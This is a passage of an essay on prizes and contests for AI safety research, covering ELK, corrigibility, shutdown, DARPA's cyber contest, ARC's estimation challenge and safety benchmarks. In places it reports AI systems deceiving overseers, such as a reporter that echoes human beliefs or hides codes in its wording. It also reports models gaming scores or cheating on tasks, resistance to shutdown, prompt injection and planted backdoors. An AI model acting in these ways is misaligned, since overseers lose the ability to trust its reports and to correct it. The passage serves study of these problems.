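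The evidence on whether the prize caused any research is anecdotal. One researcher thought that without it, an essay setting out a research agenda would have been written much later or not at all. A third-round winner had been working on the winning idea for five to ten hours a week alongside a degree, originally for an internship application. These cases suggest that the prize prompted people to write up existing ideas more often than to start on new ones, though a little more evidence could change my reading.

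Mowshowitz promised a post on the lessons of the prize but apparently never published it, though readers reminded him several times. The nearest thing to a verdict is a comment in the same discussion, in which someone who was apparently an organiser concluded that the money would do more good if it brought new people in, and that "beginners need gradual rewards, not one-shot high stakes".

The prizes carried a little prestige. CHAI (2019), a research centre at Berkeley, announced on its website that its former intern Alex Turner had won one of the two first prizes in the last round, for a paper on penalising an AI system's side effects.

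### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center asked a much narrower question in 2022. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduces it with an imaginary vault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. The system's predictor takes a possible plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond is still on its pedestal at the end.

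A plan that swaps the diamond for a good fake produces the same video as one that leaves the real diamond in place. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must have accounted for the swap somewhere, but people watching the video can't tell that the swap happened.

The obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about it. But developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two very different reporters would get all of those right. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the two reporters would answer as follows.

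| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in the training data with correct labels. The two reporters have the same loss on those rows, so training may produce either one. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

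Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A builder proposes a method for training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that method produces a dishonest reporter. The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. The builder can object that the breaker's world is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new method.

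The breaker's world doesn't have to be likely. Christiano and colleagues often assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of events linked by probabilities, though they accept that real models are messier. They argue that a method they can trust should work however the model thinks. A method that relies on people outsmarting the model could fail soon after they no longer can, leaving little time to find another. They also expect to make faster progress with simple imaginary cases than with experiments on messy real ones.

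### Judging by counterexample

The prize turned this game into a contest. The rules required a winning proposal to survive the counterexamples the organisers had already published. One of these, in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, concerns a second AI that designs experiments, such as an X-ray of the vault, to expose tampering. The experiment is useless if someone has also tampered with the sensors that record its result.

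Sam Marks had one of the best-paid ideas, which won $20,000 according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Suppose a thief hides a robbery by raising a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, and half as long in each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, which fits between two frames of the video, so a viewer notices nothing.

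The ninth and tenth robberies are almost identical, and the direct translator says both times that the diamond is gone. The human simulator says that it is gone in the ninth and safe in the tenth. Marks's idea was to punish such jumps. In a simple version,

penalty = average of |R(z) − R(z′)| over pairs of nearby states z and z′

where z is the predictor's internal state and R(z) is the probability the reporter gives that the diamond is in the vault. Between the ninth and tenth attempts, the direct translator goes from 0 to 0 and pays nothing, while the human simulator goes from 0 to 1 and pays the maximum.

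The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely changes the list, but it can change a world with the diamond into a world without it. The honest reporter's answer then has to change abruptly, and a dishonest reporter's answers may change more smoothly. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation does not obviously help, because small changes in the world can also have large effects. For example, a tiny change in a ball's momentum can put it in a completely different place a few seconds later.

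The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists sixteen of the winning people and teams under the idea of rewarding the reporter for answers that are useful to a second AI. The reporter can cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. The Center thought this trick was almost always available, so proposals vulnerable to it earned only an honourable mention and $1,000. Proposals that blocked the trick won full prizes, because the Center's counterexamples to them required a further pessimistic assumption.

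The judges did not need a measure of progress. They could reject a proposal by finding one case where it failed, and the entrant could check their argument. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* agrees with the judges that hidden codes were the submission's biggest flaw. It would have been much harder for the judges and the entrant to agree on how close the proposal was to a solution.

But the method doesn't establish whether one proposal is closer to a solution than another. A proposal that can only be defeated by a new counterexample may just fail in a less familiar way than one defeated by a known counterexample.

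The standard for winning also changed during the contest, since later entrants had to address any counterexample the Center had posted in the meantime. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight people won awards in the first batch of 30 proposals. After that, roughly one proposal in seven won. The success rate may have fallen because the standard rose or because people with strong ideas entered early. The organisers also admitted that they made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and said they had no time to correct mistakes.

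The Alignment Research Center was surprised by the quality of the submissions, though most explored approaches it had already considered. The result still partly fit its aims, because the Center had said from the start that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. Its next step was a paper on what it calls the presumption of independence, which it described as an open problem central to its approach to ELK and which none of the winning families of proposals was about.

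In a footnote to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026) call ARC's ELK prize "more pedagogical" than the new contest, which is scored automatically. Jacob Hilton had won money in the ELK prize four years earlier.

### The AI Alignment Awards

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* posed two questions and said entrants needed no experience in AI safety. One was about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but departs from it later. The other was about the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable system that lets people switch it off.

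The organisers asked for 500-word summaries so that entrants could get feedback before fully developing an idea. If there were many submissions, students would screen them and pass the better ones to the senior judges. The organisers had offered up to $100,000 for exceptional work. They received 118 submissions and awarded seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, plus five honourable mentions of $1,000. Thane Ruthenis, who had also won an ELK prize, received $11,000 for arguing that goals misgeneralise because a model in training tends to learn something upstream of the intended goal that correlates with it.

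The shutdown problem comes closer than most alignment questions to having the clear conditions that an XPRIZE needs. Nayebi (2026) lists several: the system must not try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, must not try to get it pressed, must build only successors that also obey the button, and must otherwise pursue its normal goal. A judge could check a mathematical proposal against these conditions, although someone would still have to decide whether a real system resembles the mathematics. Nayebi finds that existing proposals meet the conditions only partially, so the problem was still open three years after the awards.

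### The Corrigibility Prizes

Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. In 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began awarding recognition prizes for work on it, with himself as the only judge. Nobody has to enter; *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) says he will look for good work himself, though people can send suggestions.

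Harms paid out $27,000 in prizes in July. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026), he announced another $48,000 at the end of September and named the winners of both rounds, about two dozen researchers in roughly a dozen teams. He warned readers not to take the size of each award too seriously, since the awards represented only his "single perspective".

Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto received $14,000. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines a goal as corrigible if it gives an AI system no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal, and sets out a way to construct such goals. Harms considered none of the past year's publications a huge leap, but thought this one was perhaps the clearest advance.

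Hudson's paper dates from October 2025, before the fund existed, so the prize cannot have prompted it. Harms hopes that regular, predictable and large prizes will motivate researchers in later years, much as the reader argued in 2019. He passed over some of the subject's leading thinkers, including Christiano and Wei Dai, who won a prize in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, because they were already well known. The fund's rules also exclude his colleagues at MIRI. In a field this small, a rule against conflicts of interest can exclude some of the best entries. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center would have given $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky but could not because he was on its board.

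Even corrigibility is disputed as a goal. In the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, one reader argued that public work on corrigibility does more harm than good, because an obedient AI system would also obey people who used it to seize power. The announcement invites research on such risks, which a contest with a fixed score for corrigibility could hardly reward.

### What judges cost and what they add

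An organiser of the AI Alignment Prize said the time it took was a bigger burden than the money. Most of the people best able to judge alignment research are alignment researchers themselves, so judging takes time they could spend on research.

Harms has published unusually detailed figures on his own judging, though for grants rather than prizes. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, he says he read more than 100 applications, then asked Claude for a second opinion on 93 of them. The second pass alone took about 13 hours. He and Claude gave the same verdict on 73%, which is weak agreement, since rejecting every application would have matched his verdicts slightly more often. He changed his mind on about 13% of the applications after reading Claude's assessment and thinking again. Finished papers are probably easier to judge than plans, but one expert's judgment from a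 single reading is evidently noisy.

Delaney worries that entrants will guess what the judges like and try to impress them instead of doing good work. Harms saw signs of this among his applicants, some of whom cited his writing on corrigibility in ways he found superficial. He suspected they were following advice from their AI agents. He knows publishing his views makes this easier, but thinks the openness is worth it.

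Judges also know whose work they are reading, unlike CASP's assessors. Harms writes that in grant-making he often learns more from who an applicant is than from the application, and he regrets that this favours people who are already known. An outsider with a strange but correct idea about alignment can't point to a score like CASP's GDT_TS.

Judges' verdicts also don't measure progress over time. Anyone could calculate ImageNet's improvement in 2012 by subtracting that year's error rate from the previous year's, but a winning essay from 2018 and a winning proposal from 2022 have no common score to compare. A field that relies on judged prizes could therefore stall for years, or make a breakthrough, without a number that shows it.

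Judges can, however, reward work that nobody thought to ask for, whereas a scored contest cannot pay an entrant for showing that its score measures the wrong thing. *Embedded Agency*, a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant on agents that are part of the world they reason about, won one of the two top awards in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. The ELK rules offered money for new counterexamples and for clarifying the problem, as well as for solutions.

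Judged prizes can also help organisers find talented people. One ELK prizewinner had joined LessWrong only about a month before. A reader commenting on Delaney's essay recalls an essay competition whose sponsor hired the winner as an editor, and adds that a large prize matters less than organisers tend to think.

A panel can also refuse to pay for an entry that follows the rules as written but misses their purpose. Under the scoring rule of the 2023 trojan contest, teams had to get credit even when they had missed the planted triggers. Delaney warns that a large prize with badly written conditions invites such entries. He can imagine a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, payable only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high confidence that someone has done it, though he would rather pay for smaller advances along the way. Such a panel would have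 the same difficulty as the judges of the ELK prize. The panel could reject a proposed solution by finding one case where it failed, but if the panel found none, it would still have to decide whether it had looked hard enough.

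## Two safety goals with checkable scores: software repair and network estimation

Two recent contests gave safety goals a checkable score, and so tested the measurability explanation. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was about finding and repairing flaws in software. The Alignment Research Center's White-Box Estimation Challenge scored programs on predicting a neural network's average output from its weights.

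### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA had run a similar contest before, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2014 to 2016, in which programs detected, exploited and patched flaws in simplified software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the system that won the later contest, calls the earlier one a proof of concept on "a contrived computer architecture". The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Hospitals and energy companies depend on a lot of this software. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call the AI Cyber Challenge the largest competition so far for systems that find and patch software flaws without human help.

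The organisers took projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software, and inserted their own flaws. In some tasks a system had to search a whole project, and in others only a recent change to the code. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, teams could not interact with their systems after installing them on the contest's cloud computers. Each system had a limited budget for computing and language models.

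A system proved that it had found a flaw by submitting an input that triggered it, called a proof of vulnerability. For example, if a program reserves space for a 64-character name and never checks the length, a 65-character name makes it write into memory outside that space, which testing tools can detect. The organisers could therefore check a claimed flaw by running the program on the input, without having to judge whether a bug report was convincing.

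Patches are harder to score because they must stop the failure without breaking anything else. In the example, a patch that rejected every name would remove the flaw and make the program useless. Automatic tests catch the obvious cases, but the organisers also checked patches by hand after the competition.

Systems earned points for proofs and patches, for assessing bug reports from other tools, and for bundles that linked these. CyberScoop reports that speed and accuracy also counted, which made submitting many guesses risky.

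### What the systems found

The percentages in the table come from DARPA. The numbers of projects and real flaws come from *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a copy of the awards ceremony slides published by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second.

| | Semi-final, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 42 | 7 |
| Software projects | 5 | 28 |
| Planted flaws found | 37% | 86% |
| Planted flaws patched | 25% | 68% |
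| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Prize money | $14 million | $8.5 million |

DARPA (2024) divided the semi-final money equally among the seven teams that advanced. In the final, $4 million went to the winner, Team Atlanta.

DARPA's sources differ on how many flaws it planted in the final. The percentages in the table fit a total of 63, but the slides and DARPA's account in an interview give 70. With 70, the percentages would be 77% and 61%. The gain over the semi-final is large with either total.

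A flaw counts as found in these results if any team found it. Together, the seven teams in the final did much better than 42 teams had done a year earlier, and on a wider range of software. But the tasks were different and language models improved greatly that year, so not all of the improvement was due to the contest. The finalists also relied on older techniques for testing and analysing code. Language models accounted for $82,000 of the $359,000 that the systems spent in the final.

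The systems found 18 real flaws, which shows that skill at finding planted flaws can carry over to real ones. But nobody knows how many real flaws the 54 million lines of code contained, so the share the systems found is unknown. The trojan contests have hardly tested whether skill carries over in this way.

The systems also repaired real flaws very unevenly. Twelve of the 18 were in Java programs, and teams supplied patches for 11 of those. The other six were in C, and no team patched any of them. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* adds that the developers of one C project had found and fixed the same flaw in parallel. The systems patched about 80% of the planted flaws they found, and at that rate they would fail on six in a row less than once in 10,000 attempts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation even with so few flaws. The planted flaws were evidently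 a poor guide to how well the systems could repair natural flaws in C.

DARPA puts the average cost of a successful task at about $152 and the average time to a patch at 45 minutes. Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report bugs, range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison slightly favors the systems, because the $152 covers only computing and language models, not the two years that teams spent building them. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its own system cost $181 per competition point. That system made more than 100,000 requests to language models and wrote the longest patch of the contest, at over 300 lines.

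### After the final

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source and helped them turn the systems into products. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025) describes a further $1.4 million for teams that could show they had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure. The 83 vulnerabilities from the finalists' follow-up work suggest that the systems were useful outside the contest.

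The published systems may also be useful to attackers. A proof of vulnerability is the first step of an attack, and anyone who runs one of these systems on unpatched software can collect such proofs and ignore the patches. Attackers had already begun to use AI by 2025, according to Daily Security Review's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The results for C are worrying in this respect because the systems found six real flaws in C code and fixed none, and much operating system software is written in C.

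Defenders have an advantage because they can search their own code before they release it. But much open-source software has only a few volunteer maintainers, and a flaw stays dangerous until every user has installed the repair. A contest score for finding flaws can't measure whether attackers or defenders gain more, because a discovery by either would earn the same score.

### Predicting a network's average output

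The Alignment Research Center opened its White-Box Estimation Challenge in June 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that hosts competitions. Most of the prize money depends on a numerical score, whereas the center's earlier ELK prize relied on judges.

Contestants write a program, called an estimator, that receives the weights of a neural network and predicts the network's average output over random inputs. The networks are untrained, and the organisers draw their weights at random. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights and replaces negative results with zero:

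h₀ = X, and hₗ = max(0, Wₗ hₗ₋₁) for layers l = 1, …, L

X is a list of n independent numbers from a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Wₗ holds the weights of layer l. The estimator must predict the average of each of the n numbers in the last layer, h_L. In the contest's first scored phase, n was 256 and L was 32.

For one network, with predictions ŷᵢ and true averages yᵢ,

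score = (1/n) Σᵢ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² × max(0.1, C/B)

where C is the amount of computation the estimator used and B is the budget. The first part is the mean squared error. The second is a discount for using less than the full budget, down to a tenth of it. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that exceeds the budget gets zeros as its predictions for that network. AIcrowd counts arithmetic operations instead of seconds, so faster hardware is no advantage.

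No formula gives the true averages, so the organisers approximate them by running each network on a very large number of random inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that this takes about 15,000 times the computation an entrant is allowed.

### The sampling baseline

An entrant can use the organisers' method on a smaller scale by running the network on N random inputs and averaging the results. If a neuron's output has variance σ² from one input to the next, then

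expected squared error = σ²/N

and ten times as many runs reduce the squared error to a tenth.

One entrant measured σ² at about 0.0405, averaged over the last layer. One run of a 256-wide, 32-layer network takes 2 × 256² × 32 operations, or about 4.2 million. The budget of 272 billion operations was enough for roughly 64,850 runs, so sampling should have an error of 0.0405/64,850, or about 6.2 × 10⁻⁷. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey of methods others had published, reports an actual error of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷.

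Taking more samples does not improve the score. A sampler that uses half the budget has twice the error, but the discount then halves it, so the score is the same. To beat sampling, a method has to get more accuracy from each operation.

An estimator can easily calculate the average output of a first-layer neuron without running the network. If w is the list of weights leading into the neuron, the neuron's input has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation ‖w‖, the length of w. After negative values are set to zero, the average output is exactly ‖w‖/√(2π), or about 0.56 for a typical neuron in these networks.

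After the first layer, the values no longer follow a bell curve, and they depend on one another in complicated ways. The organisers' own method, cumulant propagation, tracks the mean and variance of each layer's values, along with other measures of their distribution's shape. Each step is approximate, and its error carries into the next layer. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of jamesrahenry's survey, cites another entrant's finding that the method's gain fell from a factor of 46 at four layers to 1.3 at 32, where the method also became unstable.

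### From random networks to dangerous behaviour

This matters for safety because a probability is also an average. Suppose a program could label everything an AI system does with 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. The average label, over all the situations the system might meet, is the probability of catastrophe. If that probability is one in a million, 65,000 random trials have only about a 6% chance of including a catastrophe. Hilton and colleagues add that a highly intelligent system may not fall for a staged temptation, so testing could miss dangerous behaviour even if it were more common.

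An estimate calculated from the weights would not depend on observing the system misbehave. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), a personal account by one of the Center's researchers, describes how the Center hopes to produce such estimates. The plan depends on at least six claims, none of which anyone has established.

1. For random networks, some algorithm that uses the weights does at least as well as sampling. The Center conjectures this for every computation that starts from a random input, and calls it the matching sampling principle. Its own methods beat sampling on wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.
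2. Researchers can keep such an algorithm accurate while training changes the network, by detecting new structure as it forms and giving it to the algorithm as advice. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates are hard to get even for tiny trained models.
3. The methods carry over from the simple networks in the contest to the far larger and more complicated ones behind language models.
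4. Someone can describe mathematically the situations a system will meet. Contestants know that their inputs are Gaussian, but there is no such description of the unusual situations in which an AI system might resist human control.
5. Someone can define catastrophe precisely enough for a program to assign the 0 or the 1.
6. When developers train a model to lower its estimated probability of catastrophe, the true probability falls too. The model might instead learn to exploit errors in the estimate.

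The contest bears directly only on the first claim. The Center had hoped for a stronger version of that claim, in which some algorithm always does strictly better than sampling. Its test was whether the algorithm's squared errors, added up as the computation grows, have a finite total. For sampling the total is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports several kinds of problem where the stronger version holds, but also a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves it in general. The original claim, which requires only that an algorithm match sampling, is still open.

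### Phase 1

The contest had a warm-up round and two phases with prizes.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date | Mid-June 2026 | 31 July | 17 October |
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Operations allowed per network | 68 billion | 272 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| Prizes for the best scores | None | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for the best idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

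The budget rose with the size of the networks, so in each round it covered about 65,000 runs.

Phase 1 had 311 entrants, by jamesrahenry's count. Many of the best published entries were refined forms of sampling. Doubling an input to these networks doubles every output, so an estimator only has to average over the directions of the inputs. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions. The mean squared error was 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ and the score 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than sampling.

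Part of this gain came from doing fewer multiplications. A known method multiplies two tables of numbers with seven smaller multiplications instead of eight. Applied five times over, it needs 7⁵ = 16,807 multiplications instead of 8⁵ = 32,768. On a set of practice networks, this improved skye_nygaard's score by a factor of 1.54 without changing the accuracy.

The contest is about reading weights, but the estimator uses the same chosen directions for every network. It uses the weights only to run the network, much as ordinary sampling does.

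Methods based on formulas did worse, and better formulas might not have helped much. One team gave its estimator the true means and the true relations between pairs of neurons at every layer, information that no real entry could have. Even then, the estimator would have placed only about fifth.

For a while, the top two entries on the public leaderboard had scores about 430 and 6,800 times better than sampling, which no published method could explain. Both disappeared when AIcrowd recomputed the leaderboard in August, without a public explanation that jamesrahenry could find. The next leader, ednacob, scored 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 35 times better than sampling, and had not published a method. jamesrahenry estimates that this error is about five times lower than any fixed set of directions of that size could achieve with ordinary averaging. If the result holds up, ednacob may have found a way to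 adapt the estimate to each network, which would be much closer to what the organisers wanted.

Hilton and colleagues had warned from the start that the operation-counting program was "definitely hackable", for example by changing numbers held in memory. An entrant called mliston also found a fault that required no tampering. For certain large calculations, the program counted multiplications but not additions, so an entry could perform roughly twice as many operations as the budget allowed. mliston reported the fault and declared the entry that had used it invalid.

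Entrants could also tune their methods to the 50 networks used for the public scores. In marius_binner's *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a contestant pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. AIcrowd replied that prizes would depend only on a re-run with new networks. That re-run could change the ranking even among honest entries, because the public networks were unusually easy, and a random draw would be that easy only about once in 500 times.

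Entrants relied heavily on language models. The organisers encouraged this and asked for full disclosure, partly to see how far the models could get on a problem with a clear score. skye_nygaard describes the code as "substantially model-written" and the explanation of how it works as an interpretation rather than a proof. One entrant, who wrote an 82-page write-up, never opened a code editor during the competition. Another entrant's model improved its score by fitting the public test cases, until a second model detected this.

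### Phase 2

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that variations on sampling had done best in Phase 1, so the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to make cumulant propagation more competitive.

Evidence suggests that the change should have this effect. jamesrahenry compared a basic formula with plain sampling on networks of many sizes and found them about equal at the Phase 1 size. For networks 1,024 neurons wide, the formula beat sampling to a depth of at least 48 layers, and Phase 2 has only 16. The evenly spread directions also require much more compute, because a complete set of the same kind for 1,024 inputs has about 1.05 million directions, 16 times as many as the budget covers at the normal compute per run.

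The organisers also tightened the rules on computation. In Phase 1, entrants could use outside software, and its running time counted as computation. In Phase 2, every calculation had to go through the operation counter, with 0.4 seconds per network allowed for bookkeeping. Automatic checks screened each entry, and AI agents and then people examined the doubtful ones. Teams could submit ten entries a day, down from 50.

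By early December 2026, neither AIcrowd nor the Alignment Research Center appeared to have named the winners of either phase. Results were originally due on 1 October, and one contestant later expected them on 15 November. The Phase 1 scores above are therefore provisional, and it is not yet public whether formulas overtook sampling in Phase 2.

### How far each score is from its goal

Both scores improved quickly, as the measurability explanation predicts. The share of planted flaws that teams found more than doubled in a year. In the six weeks of Phase 1, one published entry scored about seven times better than sampling, and the unpublished leader did even better.

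But the two improvements differ greatly in practical value. A program that finds and repairs a planted flaw in Linux-style system software already does nearly everything its users want. The remaining gap is between planted and natural flaws, and the 18 real discoveries let DARPA measure part of it. A perfect estimator for random networks would settle the first of the six claims for one kind of network, but it would not detect dangerous behaviour in any AI system. The estimation contest also has nothing comparable to the 18 real discoveries for measuring progress on the other five claims.

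The gap between the score and the Center's goal also affects what contestants work on. Faster multiplication improves the score as much as a better idea does, although the Center has no particular need for it. The organisers tried to correct for this with a discretionary prize for the best idea, so even with a goal they could score, they still needed judges to reward the progress they cared about. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) express less interest in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, performance optimisation and opaque code written by language models, which describe much of the Phase 1 leaderboard.

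In AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the organisers expect cumulant propagation to beat refined sampling in the long run, and they may yet be right. A contest on trained networks would be closer to the goal but harder to run fairly, because entrants could use huge amounts of computing beforehand to fit a predictor to that particular kind of network.

Neither contest isolates the effect of a good score. Software security had working tools, paying customers and an agreed idea of what a flaw is long before DARPA offered a prize, so the AI Cyber Challenge had much in common with a capability challenge. The White-Box Estimation Challenge is closer to a mathematics competition, but its distance from the safety goal would make failure cheap and informative. If nobody can match sampling by analysing the weights of a random network, there is little hope of doing it for a trained model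 that may have hidden behaviours, and the Center will have learned this for about $150,000 in prizes.

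## How a safety score stops measuring safety

Even with a checkable score and an honest referee, a higher score may not mean a safer system. Goodhart's law gives one reason: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People find ways to raise a score without serving its purpose, as with the TrojAI detectors that fitted one round's models and the White-Box entry that exploited a fault in the operation counter. Some safety scores are flawed even before anyone tries to raise them, because they mostly measure how capable a model is.

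### Scores that follow capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested how common this is. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. A model's value on it is its

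capability score = Σⱼ Bⱼ vⱼ

where Bⱼ is the model's rescaled score on test j and vⱼ is that test's weight. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. For n models without ties, this rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other.

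Here is an example with five invented models and only two capability tests.

| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resisting flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | −2.12 | 30 | 61 |
| B | 40 | 55 | −0.71 | 42 | 66 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 0.35 | 58 | 48 |
| D | 60 | 75 | 1.41 | 70 | 72 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 1.06 | 55 | 55 |

When scores on the two tests tend to rise together, both weights are 1/√2. Model E is 1.5 standard deviations above the average in maths and exactly average in reading, so its capability score is 1.5/√2, or 1.06. The truthfulness ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of C and E, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.9. We therefore learn little from the truthfulness test that we hadn't already learned from the capability tests. For resisting flattery, the squared differences add up to 16, so ρ is only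 0.2.

The next table gives some of the real results as percentages. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Used in research on supervising models that outperform people | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
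| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Restraint in text-based adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The first four benchmarks therefore track capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. More capable models seem to know more about ethics or facts but not to behave better, though Ren and colleagues warn against trusting that distinction without measuring each benchmark.

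A score's formula can matter as much as its subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One popular measure is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always claims 80% confidence, while another is right 50% of the time and always claims 50%. The second is perfectly calibrated, but the first has the better Brier score, 0.10 compared with 0.25. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score works well for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, but it is misleading for comparing different models.

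A safety prize for the best TruthfulQA score would mostly reward whoever had the most capable model. Organisers can largely avoid this by giving every entrant the same model, as Amazon did in its coding-assistant contest.

A safety property can matter even if it correlates highly with general capability. If more capable models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, whether or not safety research caused the improvement. Researchers who study supervision can also object that they use QuALITY only as material for measuring how much a supervision method helps. Ren and colleagues reply that current evaluations don't separate that benefit from general ability. A low correlation is weak evidence that a benchmark measures safety, because random scores would also have one. With 26 models, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 20 percentage points, so Discrim-Eval's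 33.2% is hard to distinguish from zero.

Later measurements support the idea that conduct should be tested separately. In 2025 Ren and several of the same colleagues released MASK, a benchmark that separates lying from ignorance by comparing a model's answer to a neutrally worded question with its answer when it has a reason to answer falsely. Larger models were more accurate on it but no more honest. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models then available, cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up.

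### SafeBench

The Center for AI Safety, where Ren and several of his co-authors worked, also ran SafeBench, a contest for safety benchmarks. It opened in March 2024, four months before *Safetywashing* appeared, and already required entries to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", so that work on a winning benchmark would not simply speed up AI in general. Judges also considered how beneficial progress on the benchmark would be and how easy its results were to evaluate.

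Nearly 100 entries came in, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, and eight shared the $250,000.

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Solving 40 professional-level hacking exercises |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Ways of planting trojans in language models |
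| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Exploiting 40 serious flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Resistance to jailbreaks that use text and images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Detecting models that only pretend to be aligned |
| SAD | $20,000 | What a model knows about itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Finding and correcting errors in biological lab protocols |

Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench measure dangerous capabilities, and a generally more capable model will probably score higher on all three. The judges evidently did not read the rule as requiring a low correlation with capability. Their reading is defensible, because developers need to know when a model can break into computers, and a rising Cybench score is a warning that is hard to advertise as safety progress. Anthropic and government institutes in the US and UK were already using Cybench by the time it won.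 But a safety challenge can't use such a benchmark as its target, because entrants would win by making models better at hacking.

Poser comes closer to scoring safety itself. It consists of 324 pairs of models, each with one consistently aligned model and one trained to be deceptive, and a detector has to tell them apart using only their internal workings. As in the trojan contests, the correct answers are known because the faults were planted.

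### The Inverse Scaling Prize

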